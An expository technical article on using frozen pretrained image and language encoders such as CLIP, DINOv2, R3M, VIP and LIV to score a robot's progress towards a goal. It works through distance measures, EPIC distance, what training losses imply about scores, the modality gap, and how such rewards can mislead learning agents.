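# Frozen pretrained image and language encoders as measures of progress towards a goal

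## How a pretrained encoder is used to score closeness to a goal

An encoder is a neural network that turns an image, a video or a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embedding is a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and training arranges that space so that inputs with related content tend to be close together. Since about 2022, researchers in robot learning have used this closeness to score progress. They specify a goal for a robot or simulated agent with a picture (a goal image) or a sentence (a text goal), and run the goal and the current camera image through the encoder. They then use the closeness of the two embeddings as a score for how close the robot is to finishing.

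A pretrained encoder saves engineers from writing a separate measure for every task, as they do in conventional reward design. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, gives a typical example of such a measure, which combines a distance to the target with a success condition such as the bowl resting on the plate with the gripper open. With a pretrained encoder, the engineer supplies one picture or one sentence instead. A frozen encoder is one whose pretrained weights are left unchanged. Strict zero-shot use means scoring a new task with a frozen encoder and no training data from that task or its environment. Training the encoder, or small layers on top of it, on data from the target environment counts as adaptation.

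How far the score can be trusted depends on how it relates to progress, meaning how far the task has actually advanced. Progress is determined by the physical state, such as how far a drawer has been closed, and not by the encoder's output. A single image may also contain too little information to measure progress. For example, a closed drawer looks the same before and after a robot has put a cup inside. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in general terms and treats progress as a hidden state of the task that can depend on what happened earlier.

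### Four families of encoder

An image-text encoder consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the best known, CLIP, on 400 million captioned images, so that an image and its own caption get similar embeddings and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. A sentence can serve as a goal because both networks map their inputs into the same space, although image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of it (the modality gap). SigLIP is a later family of the same type. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, report that their models outperform the original SigLIP models at every size on zero-shot classification and on matching images to text.

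Self-supervised image encoders learn from images without captions or labels. Of these, DINOv2, from Meta, is the one robot planners use most in the work covered here. It has no text network, so the goal has to be an image. DINOv2 can return a grid of embeddings for an image, one for each patch. The small version used in *Sparse Planning in Visual World Models via Cost Gradients* (2026) produces 256 patch embeddings of 384 numbers each. *DINOv3* (Siméoni et al., 2025) extended the method to larger models and more data. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a test of vision encoders on ultrasound scans, reports that the largest DINOv3 model has 7 billion parameters and that the training set has 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts.

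A third group of researchers trained encoders for robots on video of people handling objects. *R3M* (Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022) used Ego4D, a large collection of video of everyday human activity, to train an encoder meant to serve as a frozen perception module while a robot learns its task. *VIP* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) used the same footage but trained its encoder so that the distance between a frame and a goal image would reflect the number of steps between them. *LIV* (2023) added text goals to image goals.

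Video encoders take a clip as input, so their embeddings can carry motion and the order of events. ViCLIP and the version of S3D that robotics researchers have used were trained on clips paired with text. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA 2 without text, by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict the embeddings of the hidden parts. They used more than a million hours of video and a million still images, each repeated to make a clip. When they used V-JEPA 2 with a robot arm, however, they encoded each camera frame separately, so it worked as an image encoder.

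The choice of encoder partly determines how the goal is specified. Zhang and colleagues found that most progress models use language, which is easy to write but leaves physical details open ("put the cup on the shelf" does not specify where, or which way up). A goal image specifies those details, but it also specifies the viewpoint, the lighting, the robot's appearance and the layout of the scene, which may not matter to the task.

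### From two embeddings to one number

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings. For a frame *u* and a goal *g* it is

$$\cos(u,g)=\frac{u\cdot g}{\|u\|\,\|g\|}$$

where the top line multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and the length ‖*u*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). Euclidean distance is the straight line between the two points:

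$$d(u,g)=\|u-g\|=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (u_i-g_i)^2}$$

A smaller distance between embeddings means a closer match, so researchers negate the distance to get a score that rises as the match improves. CLIP is trained by comparing embeddings with cosine similarity. Ma and colleagues use negative Euclidean distance, and Assran and colleagues add up the absolute differences between the embeddings' entries.

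If both embeddings have length 1, cosine and Euclidean distance can never disagree about which of two frames is nearer the goal. Multiplying out the square gives

$$\|u-g\|^2=\|u\|^2+\|g\|^2-2\,u\cdot g=2-2\cos(u,g)$$

so whenever the cosine goes up, the distance goes down.

Suppose a robot has to push a drawer shut, and an encoder with only three numbers per image (real ones have hundreds) gives the goal image the embedding (0, 0.6, 0.8). The goal image comes from another day, under a different lamp, so even a frame showing the drawer fully shut does not match it exactly.

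| Frame | Embedding | Cosine similarity to goal | Euclidean distance to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1.41 |
| Half-finished | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.48 | 1.02 |
| Finished | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.28 |

Both columns put the frames in the right order but space them differently. The cosine rises by 0.48 at each step, while the distance falls by 0.39 and then by 0.74. The agreement about order depends on the lengths of the embeddings. If every entry of the finished frame's embedding is doubled, to (0, 1.6, 1.2), its cosine stays at 0.96 but its distance grows to 1.08, which puts it behind the half-finished frame. This matters in practice because some planners, such as the one in *Sparse Planning in Visual World Models via Cost Gradients*, measure Euclidean distance on DINOv2 embeddings without rescaling them first.

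A score of 0.48 means "half done" here only because the example uses convenient numbers, and neither formula guarantees that match. Zhang and colleagues describe a frozen model's score as a semantic prior, a hint about content, and note that users often have to normalise it, set a threshold or take differences before it works as a reward.

### What retrieval, learning and planning require

If the robot's arm blocks part of the view in the half-finished frame, that frame's embedding might become (0.96, 0, −0.28). Its cosine similarity to the goal would then drop from 0.48 to −0.22, below the start frame's. How much this matters depends on what the score is used for.

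A program that searches a recording for the frame that best matches the goal only needs the finished frame to score highest. Choosing the best of several complete attempts requires slightly more, but as Liang and colleagues point out, the scores only have to rank the attempts in the right order.

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025) defines reinforcement learning as a framework for agents that learn from experience to maximise a single number, the reward. The agent observes, acts, receives a reward and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. Often the only reward available is sparse, meaning that it is zero except at the moment of success. An untrained agent that acts more or less at random may never succeed, and when it does, it still has to work out which of its many earlier actions contributed.

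A similarity reward uses a similarity score as the agent's reward at every step. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) use the simplest form of this method in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. They encode a one-sentence text goal ("a humanoid robot kneeling") once. They store images of the agent's observations, pass them through CLIP in batches, and record each image's cosine similarity to the goal as the reward for that step. They then run an ordinary learning algorithm on these rewards.

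For the score to help as a reward, it has to rise along the way to the goal. With the blocked view, an agent that starts to push the drawer in the right direction receives less reward than one that stands still, so it may well learn to stand still. Ma and colleagues use the change in score from one step to the next as the reward. In the example, this is −0.15 for the first half of the push and +1.28 for the second. The total is 1.13, the same as without the obstruction, but the agent has to go through the negative reward before it can discover the positive one. Rocamonde and colleagues found a similar problem in MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a small car has to reach the top of a hill. In the plain version of the scene, the CLIP score had its maximum in roughly the right place but a poor slope leading up to it, and they could not train an agent on it.

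Planning replaces trial and error with computation. The agent has a world model, a learned model that predicts future observations or embeddings from actions, and it tries out actions there before it moves. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) describes a widely used design, DINO-WM, in which the DINOv2 encoder stays frozen and only the predictor learns. (The encoder need not be pretrained: *When to Refine* (2026) describes LeWorldModel, which trains encoder and predictor together from pixels.) The planner of Assran and colleagues works as follows:

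1. It encodes the current camera frame and the goal image.
2. It samples many short sequences of arm movements at random and predicts the embedding that each would lead to.
3. It scores each sequence by the distance between the predicted embedding and the goal's.
4. It keeps the best sequences, samples new ones around them, and repeats this several times.
5. It executes the first movement of the winning sequence, takes a new picture and starts again.

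The predictor predicts future states, and the frozen encoder provides the measure of how close they are to the goal. The predictor was trained on under 62 hours of robot video, with no data from the two laboratories where it was tested.

A planner of this kind compares futures a few movements away and must rank them correctly. It compares the start with the finish only when the finish is within reach. With the blocked view, a planner that can look only half a push ahead ranks doing nothing (0) above pushing (−0.22). *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an abstract example of the problem. A user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent behaves perfectly as long as A is within reach. Once A is out of reach, the agent heads for C, the worst of the three. When the arm had to pick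 up an object and place it elsewhere, Assran and colleagues gave the planner two intermediate goal images before the final one, which shortens the stretch over which the distance has to be reliable.

Distance to the goal can mislead even when the encoding is good. Some tasks require a step away from the goal's appearance, as when a gripper has to let go and back off to get a better hold. Liang and colleagues note that a distance measure can count this as a setback even though the task is advancing. Accurate prediction does not fix a poor distance measure either. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues that success at predicting embeddings does not prove that they preserve the distinctions that matter for reward or for what the agent can reach.

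Liang and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that, in general, a score needs to be more accurate under greater optimisation pressure, meaning when an agent or planner searches harder for behaviour that scores highly. Picking one of ten recordings applies little pressure. Over millions of steps, a reinforcement learning agent can find situations where the score doesn't reflect progress on the task, so they rank reinforcement learning as the most demanding use of the score.

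### EPIC distance

One way to test a similarity reward is to train an agent on it, but this takes a lot of compute, and if the agent fails, it is unclear whether the reward or the learning algorithm caused the failure. Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, which compares two reward functions directly, without any training.

It begins by removing shaping. Shaping is extra reward of the form γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), where Φ is any score for states, *s* and *s*′ are the states before and after a step, and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. Along a path these extras cancel except at the two ends, and they leave the best behaviour unchanged, so two rewards that differ only by shaping ought to count as equal. The method subtracts from each reward an average over randomly drawn states and actions, in such a way that any shaping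 drops out. It then computes the correlation *r* between what is left of the two rewards, over a chosen sample of steps, and converts it into a distance:

$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{2}}$$

Perfect agreement (*r* = 1) gives 0 and perfect opposition (*r* = −1) gives 1. A correlation of 0.5 gives √(0.5/2) = √0.25 = 0.5, which is better than the 0.71 for a score with no correlation to the truth (*r* = 0). Multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it also leaves the result unchanged, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) restates. The step-to-step reward of Ma and colleagues differs only by scale and shaping from the negative distance they build it from, so the two count as equivalent.

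Rocamonde and colleagues apply the measure to tasks whose true reward is 1 in goal states and 0 everywhere else. For these tasks, removing the shaping is the same as subtracting a mean, and *r* depends on how far the average score in goal states is above the average elsewhere, relative to the spread of the scores. They describe it as measuring how well CLIP "separates goal states from non-goal states".

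A score can separate success from failure well and still slope the wrong way partway through the task, as the drawer shows. With equal weight on the three frames and success labels of 0, 0 and 1, the well-behaved scores (0, 0.48, 0.96) have a correlation of 0.87 with the labels and an EPIC distance of 0.26. The scores with the blocked view (0, −0.22, 0.96) have a correlation of 0.98 and a distance of 0.09. The score that would mislead a learner looks better because the success label is the same for a half-shut drawer as for an untouched one. Progress labels of 0, 0.5 and 1 reverse the ranking, with a distance of 0 for the well-behaved scores and 0.34 for the others. An EPIC distance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which labels were used.

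The sample of states matters as much. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. The limit loosens as the steps that the optimised agent takes become rarer in the sample, and there is no guarantee if the sample omits them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that EPIC removes shaping by averaging, which involves evaluating a learned reward on steps unlike any in its training data, where it may be inaccurate.

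## What the training objectives say about distance

Pretraining adjusts a network to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. The loss determines which differences between two images must appear as distance between their embeddings. None of the losses used to train the encoders introduced above measures physical progress, though some use a substitute, such as elapsed time in a video. Finding the minimum of a loss shows how a perfectly trained encoder would score a half-finished task. Real networks only approximate that minimum, so this analysis can show that a loss guarantees nothing about progress, but not that a particular encoder fails to measure it.

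### The optimum of the image-text loss

CLIP's training data comes in batches of *N* captioned images, and for each image the model has to pick out the right caption from the *N* in the batch. In the notation of Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, the loss for image *i* with caption *t*ᵢ is, up to a constant factor,

$$-\log\frac{\exp(s(i,t_i)/\kappa)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s(i,t_j)/\kappa)}$$

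where *s* is the cosine similarity and κ, the temperature, sets how much a difference in score counts. A matching term runs the other way and picks the right image for each caption.

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, and Bayes' rule supplies those. The right caption comes from *p*(*t*|*i*), the distribution of captions that people write for this image, and the others come from *p*(*t*), the distribution of captions in general. The probability that caption *t*ₖ is the right one is then

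$$\frac{p(t_k|i)\prod_{j\neq k}p(t_j)}{\sum_m p(t_m|i)\prod_{j\neq m}p(t_j)}=\frac{p(t_k|i)/p(t_k)}{\sum_m p(t_m|i)/p(t_m)}$$

For the two fractions to agree, exp(*s*/κ) has to be proportional to *p*(*t*|*i*)/*p*(*t*). Picking captions for images leaves the factor of proportionality free to vary from image to image, and picking images for captions leaves it free to vary from caption to caption. With both terms in the loss it has to be a single constant, so

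$$s^*(i,t)=\kappa\log\frac{p(i,t)}{p(i)\,p(t)}+c$$

The ratio compares how often the image and caption occur together with how often they would by chance. Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) states this result for the two-way loss, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) adds that the temperature changes only the scale and the offset. SigLIP's loss trains the model to classify each pair as matching or not, instead of choosing among *N* captions, but *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) relates its optimum to the same ratio.

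When the text goal is fixed, *p*(*t*) is the same for every frame, so the optimal score ranks frames by *p*(*t*|*i*), the probability that someone would give image *i* the caption *t*. Suppose a robot has to pull a drawer all the way out, the text goal is "an open drawer", and people are slightly more likely to write that caption for a half-open drawer than for a fully open one, perhaps because photographers like to show the contents. The optimal score would then rank the half-open drawer above the fully open one.

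| Frame | Share with the caption "an open drawer" | Ratio to chance | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.01% | 0.1 | −2.3 |
| Half-open | 12% | 120 | 4.8 |
| Fully open | 10% | 100 | 4.6 |

With these invented shares, a perfect encoder's score rises steeply as the drawer starts to open, then falls a little over the second half of the pull. The fall is not an error, because both pictures show an open drawer and the loss only concerns which captions go with which pictures. A more exact sentence ("a drawer pulled out as far as it goes") helps to the extent that people write such captions, and they seldom have a reason to.

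There is some dispute about how closely trained embeddings follow this optimum. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) notes that pointwise mutual information ranges from minus infinity, for pairs that never occur together, to a small positive value, while a similarity function such as cosine has a limited range. It also cites evidence that approximating mutual information more closely does not appear to give better representations, and concludes that representation learning does not depend on it. This weakens any prediction about a particular encoder. CLIP may well separate half-open from fully open drawers because the difference helps it match other captions, such as "an overflowing drawer", but the loss does not require the score for "an open drawer" to track how far the drawer is open.

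### R3M puts frames in order but has no goal

Nair and colleagues trained R3M on video, which does contain the order of events. Their loss is a weighted sum of a time-contrastive term, a language term and a penalty on large embeddings. The time-contrastive term takes frames *i*, *j* and *k* from one clip, in order of time, together with a frame from another video. With *d* for Euclidean distance between embeddings, it is

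$$-\log\frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)}+e^{-d(i,k)}+e^{-d(i,\text{other})}}$$

The term falls as frame *j* gets closer to frame *i* than the other two frames are. It includes only distances from *i*, the earliest frame. A goal image is the latest frame, *k*, so measuring progress requires knowing whether *i* or *j* is closer to *k*, but the term does not include the distance from *j* to *k*.

Suppose a robot has to shut a drawer and each embedding is a single number: 0 at the start, −1 with the drawer half-shut and 1.5 with it shut. The distances from the start are 1 and 1.5, the order that lowers the loss. But the half-shut frame is 2.5 from the goal and the start frame only 1.5, so the measured distance to the goal grows as the robot half-shuts the drawer. Longer clips add more comparisons, but a path that swings from side to side, with each swing much wider than the last, satisfies all of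 them. A real network is unlikely to learn anything so extreme, but when Ma and colleagues trained two-number embeddings with a time-contrastive loss on 100 demonstrations of one simulated door-opening task, the distance to the last frame had many local minima along the way.

The language term comes closer to measuring progress. Nair and colleagues train an extra network that takes a sentence and the embeddings of the first frame and a later frame, and outputs a score. The score has to rise during the clip and be higher for the right sentence than for one from another video. Because the extra network computes the score, the image embeddings only have to contain the relevant information in a form it can use, and the distances between them need not reflect that information. Measuring distance to a goal image with the frozen image encoder leaves out the extra network.

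The penalty in R3M's training objective pushes the numbers in each embedding towards zero to keep the embedding compact. It applies to one frame at a time and doesn't depend on a goal. These properties are not a problem for R3M's intended use as a perception module, because the policy network can learn from demonstrations which parts of the embedding matter.

### VIP builds the goal into the distance

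Ma and colleagues started from reinforcement learning. They define a reward of 0 when the current frame *o* is the goal *g* and −1 otherwise, so every step short of the goal costs one point. The value *V* of a frame is the total future reward from there, discounted by γ at each step. For a frame *K* steps from the goal on the shortest path,

$$V(o;g)=-(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{K-1})=-\frac{1-\gamma^K}{1-\gamma}$$

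which is a discounted count of the remaining steps, with a minus sign.

One would normally learn such values from an agent's recorded actions, and video of people has no action labels. Ma and colleagues get around this with a result from convex optimisation. They write down the search for the best human behaviour, with a charge for straying from what people in the videos actually did, and convert it into an equivalent search over value functions. The actions then drop out:

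$$\max_\phi\min_V\;\mathbb{E}_g\Big[(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(o_{\text{start}};g)\big]+\log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp\big(r(o,g)+\gamma V(o';g)-V(o;g)\big)\big]\Big]$$

Here φ is the encoder, *r* is the reward just defined and *o*′ is the frame after *o*. The conversion assumes that an action always has the same outcome, so the next frame in the video can stand for what would happen next. The term inside the exponential is the gap between a frame's value and the value implied by the frame after it. This gap is zero when the values are consistent.

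Two further steps lead to the loss they train on. They assume that the inner search over *V* has found its solution and replace that solution with a formula, *V* = −*d*(*o*), where *d*(*o*) is the Euclidean distance between the embeddings of *o* and *g*. A change of sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and an upper bound replaces the logarithm because it is numerically more stable. For frames short of the goal this gives

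$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[d(o_{\text{start}})]+\log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp\big(1+\gamma\,d(o')-d(o)\big)\big]$$

(This matches the pseudocode of Ma and colleagues. The equation displayed in their main text has the signs of the last two distances reversed.)

Minimising *d*(*o*_start) pulls the start of the clip towards the goal. The exponential grows as a frame's distance falls below 1 + γ*d*(*o*′), so it pushes each frame about one step further from the goal than its successor. With γ = 0.98, the value Ma and colleagues used, the distances that equal 1 + γ*d*(*o*′) at every frame before the goal are 0, 1, 1.98, 2.94 and so on, counting back from the goal. Every distance in this loss is to the goal, unlike in R3M's time-contrastive term. Ma and colleagues prove that the distance falls at every step along an optimal path if outcomes are deterministic and negative distance can represent the optimal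 values exactly.

Even an ideal VIP distance would fall unevenly as an agent approached the goal, though it would still order the frames correctly. It would be 43.4 at 100 steps from the goal and 31.8 at 50 steps, so an agent halfway through in time would have covered only 27% of that distance.

The more serious limitation is that the loss measures distance in video frames. Ma and colleagues cut Ego4D into clips of 10 to 150 frames, sample shorter stretches from them, and treat the last frame of each stretch as its goal, whether or not the person had finished anything by then. If someone pulls a drawer halfway open, stops to talk, and then continues, the loss counts the conversation as part of the distance. The argument that VIP's distance measures progress therefore depends on people in the videos moving fairly directly to where they end up, and on the same being true of robots.

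### Text goals in LIV

*LIV* extends the method by putting the embedding of a sentence *l* where VIP has the embedding of the goal image. One consequence is a link to CLIP. Suppose every video consists of a single captioned frame, repeated. Then *o* and *o*′ are the same picture, and with *S* for the similarity score the loss becomes

$$-(1-\gamma)\,S(g,l)+\log\mathbb{E}_{g'}\big[\exp\big((1-\gamma)\,S(g',l)\big)\big]+1$$

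where *g*′ runs over frames from the whole dataset. Apart from the constant 1 and the scale, this is the loss for matching images to captions. CLIP's objective is therefore what remains of this one when nothing in the video moves.

The loss that the LIV researchers actually trained on is more modest. It keeps VIP's term for image goals and adds the contrastive image-text loss, which ties each sentence to the last frame of its clip. Neither part directly trains the distance from an intermediate frame to the sentence, so that distance has to come indirectly, through the last frame. LIV uses cosine similarity, and the angles θ between embeddings obey the triangle inequality:

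$$|\theta(o,l)-\theta(o,g)|\le\theta(g,l)$$

How well progress towards a text goal follows progress towards an image goal depends on how closely training has brought text and images together. If the goal sentence lies 5° from the last frame, any frame's angle to the sentence differs from its angle to the last frame by at most 5°, so two frames whose angles to the last frame differ by more than 10° keep their order when measured against the sentence. If the sentence is 60° away, the two angles can differ by up to 60°, which allows almost any order.

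### Invariance in self-supervised image encoders

DINOv2's training data has no captions or time order. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* describes recent methods of this general type as raising the cosine similarity between related inputs while keeping the representations spread out. For images, the related inputs are typically altered copies of one photograph, with different crops, changed colours and sometimes a left-right flip. A network that gives all the copies the same embedding has discarded whatever the alterations changed, such as where things are in the frame, how large they appear and which way round the picture is.

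A robot can ignore some of these details, but its task may be to change others. Suppose it has to slide a cup from the left side of a plain table to the right. The picture at the start is nearly a mirror image of the picture at the end, and each could almost be a shifted crop of the other. The closer training has brought the encoder to perfect invariance, the less the score changes as the cup moves. This is less of a problem for the drawer, since any crop that includes the drawer and its cabinet still shows how far open it is. DINOv2's training objective also has a term for individual patches, in which the network predicts hidden parts of the image, and this encourages the patch embeddings to preserve local detail. A planner that compares the whole grid of patch embeddings should therefore lose less of this detail than one that compares a single summary vector.

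An invariance does no harm when the task has the same symmetry. Koussios and colleagues deliberately train left-right invariance into a CLIP-type reward model for CartPole, where a cart balances a pole and a tilt of 15° to the left is as bad as 15° to the right. They do not apply it to MountainCar, where the car must climb the hill on one particular side.

### Actions that are hard to undo

VIP sets *V* = −*d*, and the distance from *o* to *g* equals the distance from *g* to *o*, so both directions get the same value whatever the training data. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes a reversible environment. Knocking over a glass of water might take one step, while refilling it and drying the table might take thirty. With γ = 0.98, the true values are then −1 for knocking the glass over and −22.7 for undoing it. A single distance can match only one of these values or fall between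 them.

An error of this kind can make a state look close to the goal when the goal is many steps away or unreachable. If the distance reflects the easy direction and the goal image shows a full glass, a spill would count as a setback of about one step. Training on video of people may well push the distance that way, since such video probably shows irreversible actions, such as breaking an egg, far more often than their reverse. Ma and colleagues report that they did not see the symmetry assumption hurt performance in practice, but most of their simulated tasks involve drawers, doors and switches, which are easy to reverse. They suggest replacing the distance with a quasimetric, which keeps the triangle inequality but can differ in the two directions. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so switching to it does not help with image goals.

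### One vector per image

The size of the embedding sets another limit. In a table that scores *N* images against *N* captions, each entry is the dot product of the *d* numbers for an image and the *d* numbers for a caption. The table's rank, or number of independent rows, is therefore at most *d*, and adding a constant to every entry raises it by at most one. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a survey, reports the corresponding proof that embeddings of *d* numbers cannot exactly reproduce a table of true log ratios whose rank is above *d* + 1. CLIP has far more training pairs than numbers per embedding, so it almost certainly has to approximate the table. Preserving distinctions that rarely help to pick a caption reduces its loss the least.

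Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, make a stronger claim about which distinctions are lost. They imagine encoders that can assign any unit vector to each image and sentence, with cosine similarity as the score. They assume that there are no more object concepts than dimensions, and that each concept has one representative image and one text. They then ask whether any arrangement of the vectors can represent which objects are present and also correctly represent attributes, spatial relations or negation.

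For a picture of two objects *x* and *y*, they look for the vector most similar to the vectors of *x* and *y* and least similar to those of all other objects. They assume that the vectors of all the objects add up to roughly zero. The best position is then midway between the two objects, in the direction of **i**(*x*) + **i**(*y*). Next they treat an attribute such as "red" as a small shift towards the text vector for "red", with the same size for either object. A picture of a red cup and a blue bowl therefore lies in the direction of

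$$(1-\delta)\big(\mathbf{i}(\text{cup})+\mathbf{i}(\text{bowl})\big)+p\,\mathbf{t}(\text{red})+q\,\mathbf{t}(\text{blue})$$

where δ, *p* and *q* are fixed numbers. A blue cup and a red bowl give exactly the same sum, so the two pictures get the same embedding. A goal image of one arrangement would then give a perfect score to the other.

They use similar arguments for the other cases. In one, three pictures show the same two objects. Picture 1 has the objects in the same location in the frame as picture 2 and in the same left-right relation as picture 3. Picture 1 should be extra similar to both, but in the best arrangement its extra similarity to one is exactly the negative of its extra similarity to the other. For negation, the best vector for "not a chair" is the opposite of the one for a chair, so "not a chair" and "not a penguin" are as dissimilar as "chair" and "penguin", although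 many pictures fit both negated phrases.

Kang and colleagues claim in their abstract that no CLIP-like space can satisfy any two of the four requirements, but each of their proofs pairs the recognition of objects with one of the other three. Their argument about attributes also has a gap. They state their requirements as strict inequalities (a picture of a cup must be more similar to "cup" than to "bowl"), but the proof uses the one arrangement that maximises an objective. The inequalities leave room to move the embedding of a red cup and blue bowl slightly away from that of a blue cup and red bowl, which would make the two pictures distinct without violating any of the requirements about objects. Kang and colleagues check that random noise in the vectors leaves the two embeddings almost identical, but a trained network could add a systematic component for the combination "red cup", which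 random noise does not represent. Real CLIP embeddings also crowd into part of the space, as they note in their review of earlier work, so the assumption that the object vectors cancel out is doubtful for CLIP.

The argument still gives a reason to expect problems, because if an embedding depends mostly on which objects are present and only slightly on their arrangement, a change in lighting or viewpoint can easily outweigh the change in arrangement that a robot needs to detect. Kang and colleagues propose a remedy that fits this reading. They keep CLIP frozen, compare every image patch with every word, and train a small network on the resulting map of similarities. If this recovers spatial relations, much of the information must have been in the frozen network before it reduced the image to one vector.

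### Adding the score to a reward or using it alone

Once there is a score, it matters how the agent receives it. The shaping that EPIC distance removes is called potential-based, and Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding it to a task's true reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Over an episode of *T* steps only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

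If Φ counts as zero once the episode is over, this leaves only −Φ(*s*₀), and the agent can't influence where it starts. This holds for any Φ, so a similarity score that rises as the agent moves away from the goal can slow learning but cannot make failure the best policy.

The guarantee does not hold when the score itself is the reward at every step, as in Rocamonde et al. and Koussios et al. In the previous section's example, cosine similarity is 0 at the start, 0.48 with the drawer half-shut and 0.96 with it shut. If the episode ends on success, an agent that shuts the drawer in two steps collects 0.48 + 0.96 = 1.44, while one that stops halfway and waits for ten steps collects 10 × 0.48 = 4.8. The best policy is to leave the drawer half-open, even though the score ranks every frame correctly. If the true reward is instead 1 for success, with the same score added as shaping and no discounting,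 the first agent gets 1 and the second gets 0.

The result also depends on where zero is on the scale. Subtracting 1 from every score, a change that EPIC distance ignores, gives −0.56 for shutting the drawer and −5.2 for waiting, so finishing again scores higher. Negative distance behaves like these shifted scores. It favours short episodes, including those that end early because the robot falls over. Neither distortion arises in episodes of fixed length, where the agent does best to reach the highest-scoring state quickly and stay there.

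VIP's step-to-step reward looks like shaping, and *LIV* calls it a potential-based reward. Ma and colleagues split it as follows, with *S* for negative distance to the goal:

$$S(o')-S(o)=(1-\gamma)\,S(o')+\big(\gamma S(o')-S(o)\big)$$

The bracketed part on the right is shaping and does not affect the best policy. The remaining term is the raw score, scaled down to a fiftieth when γ is 0.98. Ma and colleagues are right that the best policy is preserved, but it is the best policy for the embedding distance, not for the task. In strict zero-shot use, there is no true reward to add the score to. If the encoder scores a state highest when the task is unfinished, taking differences between steps does not correct that.

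## The separation of image and text embeddings and its effect on scores

The optimal score for CLIP's loss contains a free constant *c*, so the loss does not determine the overall level of the scores. In trained encoders, this level is low. A photograph is usually much more similar to an unrelated photograph than to its own caption because of the modality gap between image and text embeddings.

### Measuring the gap

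Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, ran 5,000 captioned photographs through CLIP. They averaged the image embeddings *x* and the text embeddings *y* separately and measured the distance between the two averages:

$$\Delta=\Big\|\frac1n\sum_i x_i-\frac1n\sum_i y_i\Big\|=0.82$$

For comparison, two embeddings at right angles would be 1.41 apart, since all the embeddings have length 1. The same separation has also been found in models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

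Each kind of embedding also occupies a narrow region. The average cosine similarity was 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two captions. If these figures and the gap describe the same embeddings, the average similarity between an image and a caption was about 0.15. With 5,000 embeddings, the average similarity within a group nearly equals the squared length of the group's mean, so expanding Δ² gives (0.47 + 0.51 − 0.82²)/2 for the similarity between groups.

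Newer encoders still have the gap. SigLIP 2 is trained with an image-to-image objective that the original SigLIP lacks, yet Herzog and Wang (2026) found almost identical similarity distributions in the two models (*Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*). *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes the gap as pronounced in many CLIP-like models.

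### Disputed causes

Liang, Zhang and colleagues traced the gap partly to the networks' state before training. An untrained network produces embeddings that lie in a narrow cone. In one image network with random weights, the average similarity between embeddings was 0.99. Different random weights gave different cones, and CLIP's two networks start with different weights.

Training then keeps the image and text cones apart. Shifting a trained CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other raised the loss at the low temperature CLIP uses (0.01), but closing the gap lowered the loss at higher temperatures. In two models trained from scratch, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 in one and from 0.04 to 0.75 in the other, where it had been almost removed before training. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remains after training even in a simulation without any of the previously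 proposed causes, and suggests calling it the "contrastive gap".

Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) use theory to reach a different conclusion in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*. They prove that, with unlimited data, the gap is zero at the minimum of the loss, even if each kind of embedding has to stay in a cone. A gap remains only if image and caption embeddings collapse into different subspaces, so that each kind leaves some directions unused. They found such unused directions in CLIP. Their result is compatible with the shifting experiment because it describes the best possible arrangement of all the embeddings, while the experiment moved existing embeddings along one line. The loss can rise along that line even if a better arrangement without a gap exists elsewhere.

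### When the offset changes a decision

For scoring progress, the cause matters less than the arithmetic. Let *m* be the average image embedding and write each frame as *u* = *m* + *v*, where *v* is what distinguishes this frame from the average. The score against a text goal *g* is then

$$u\cdot g=m\cdot g+v\cdot g$$

and the first term is the same for every frame. Suppose a robot has to shut a drawer and the text goal is "a shut drawer" (the numbers are invented, but of a size typical for CLIP).

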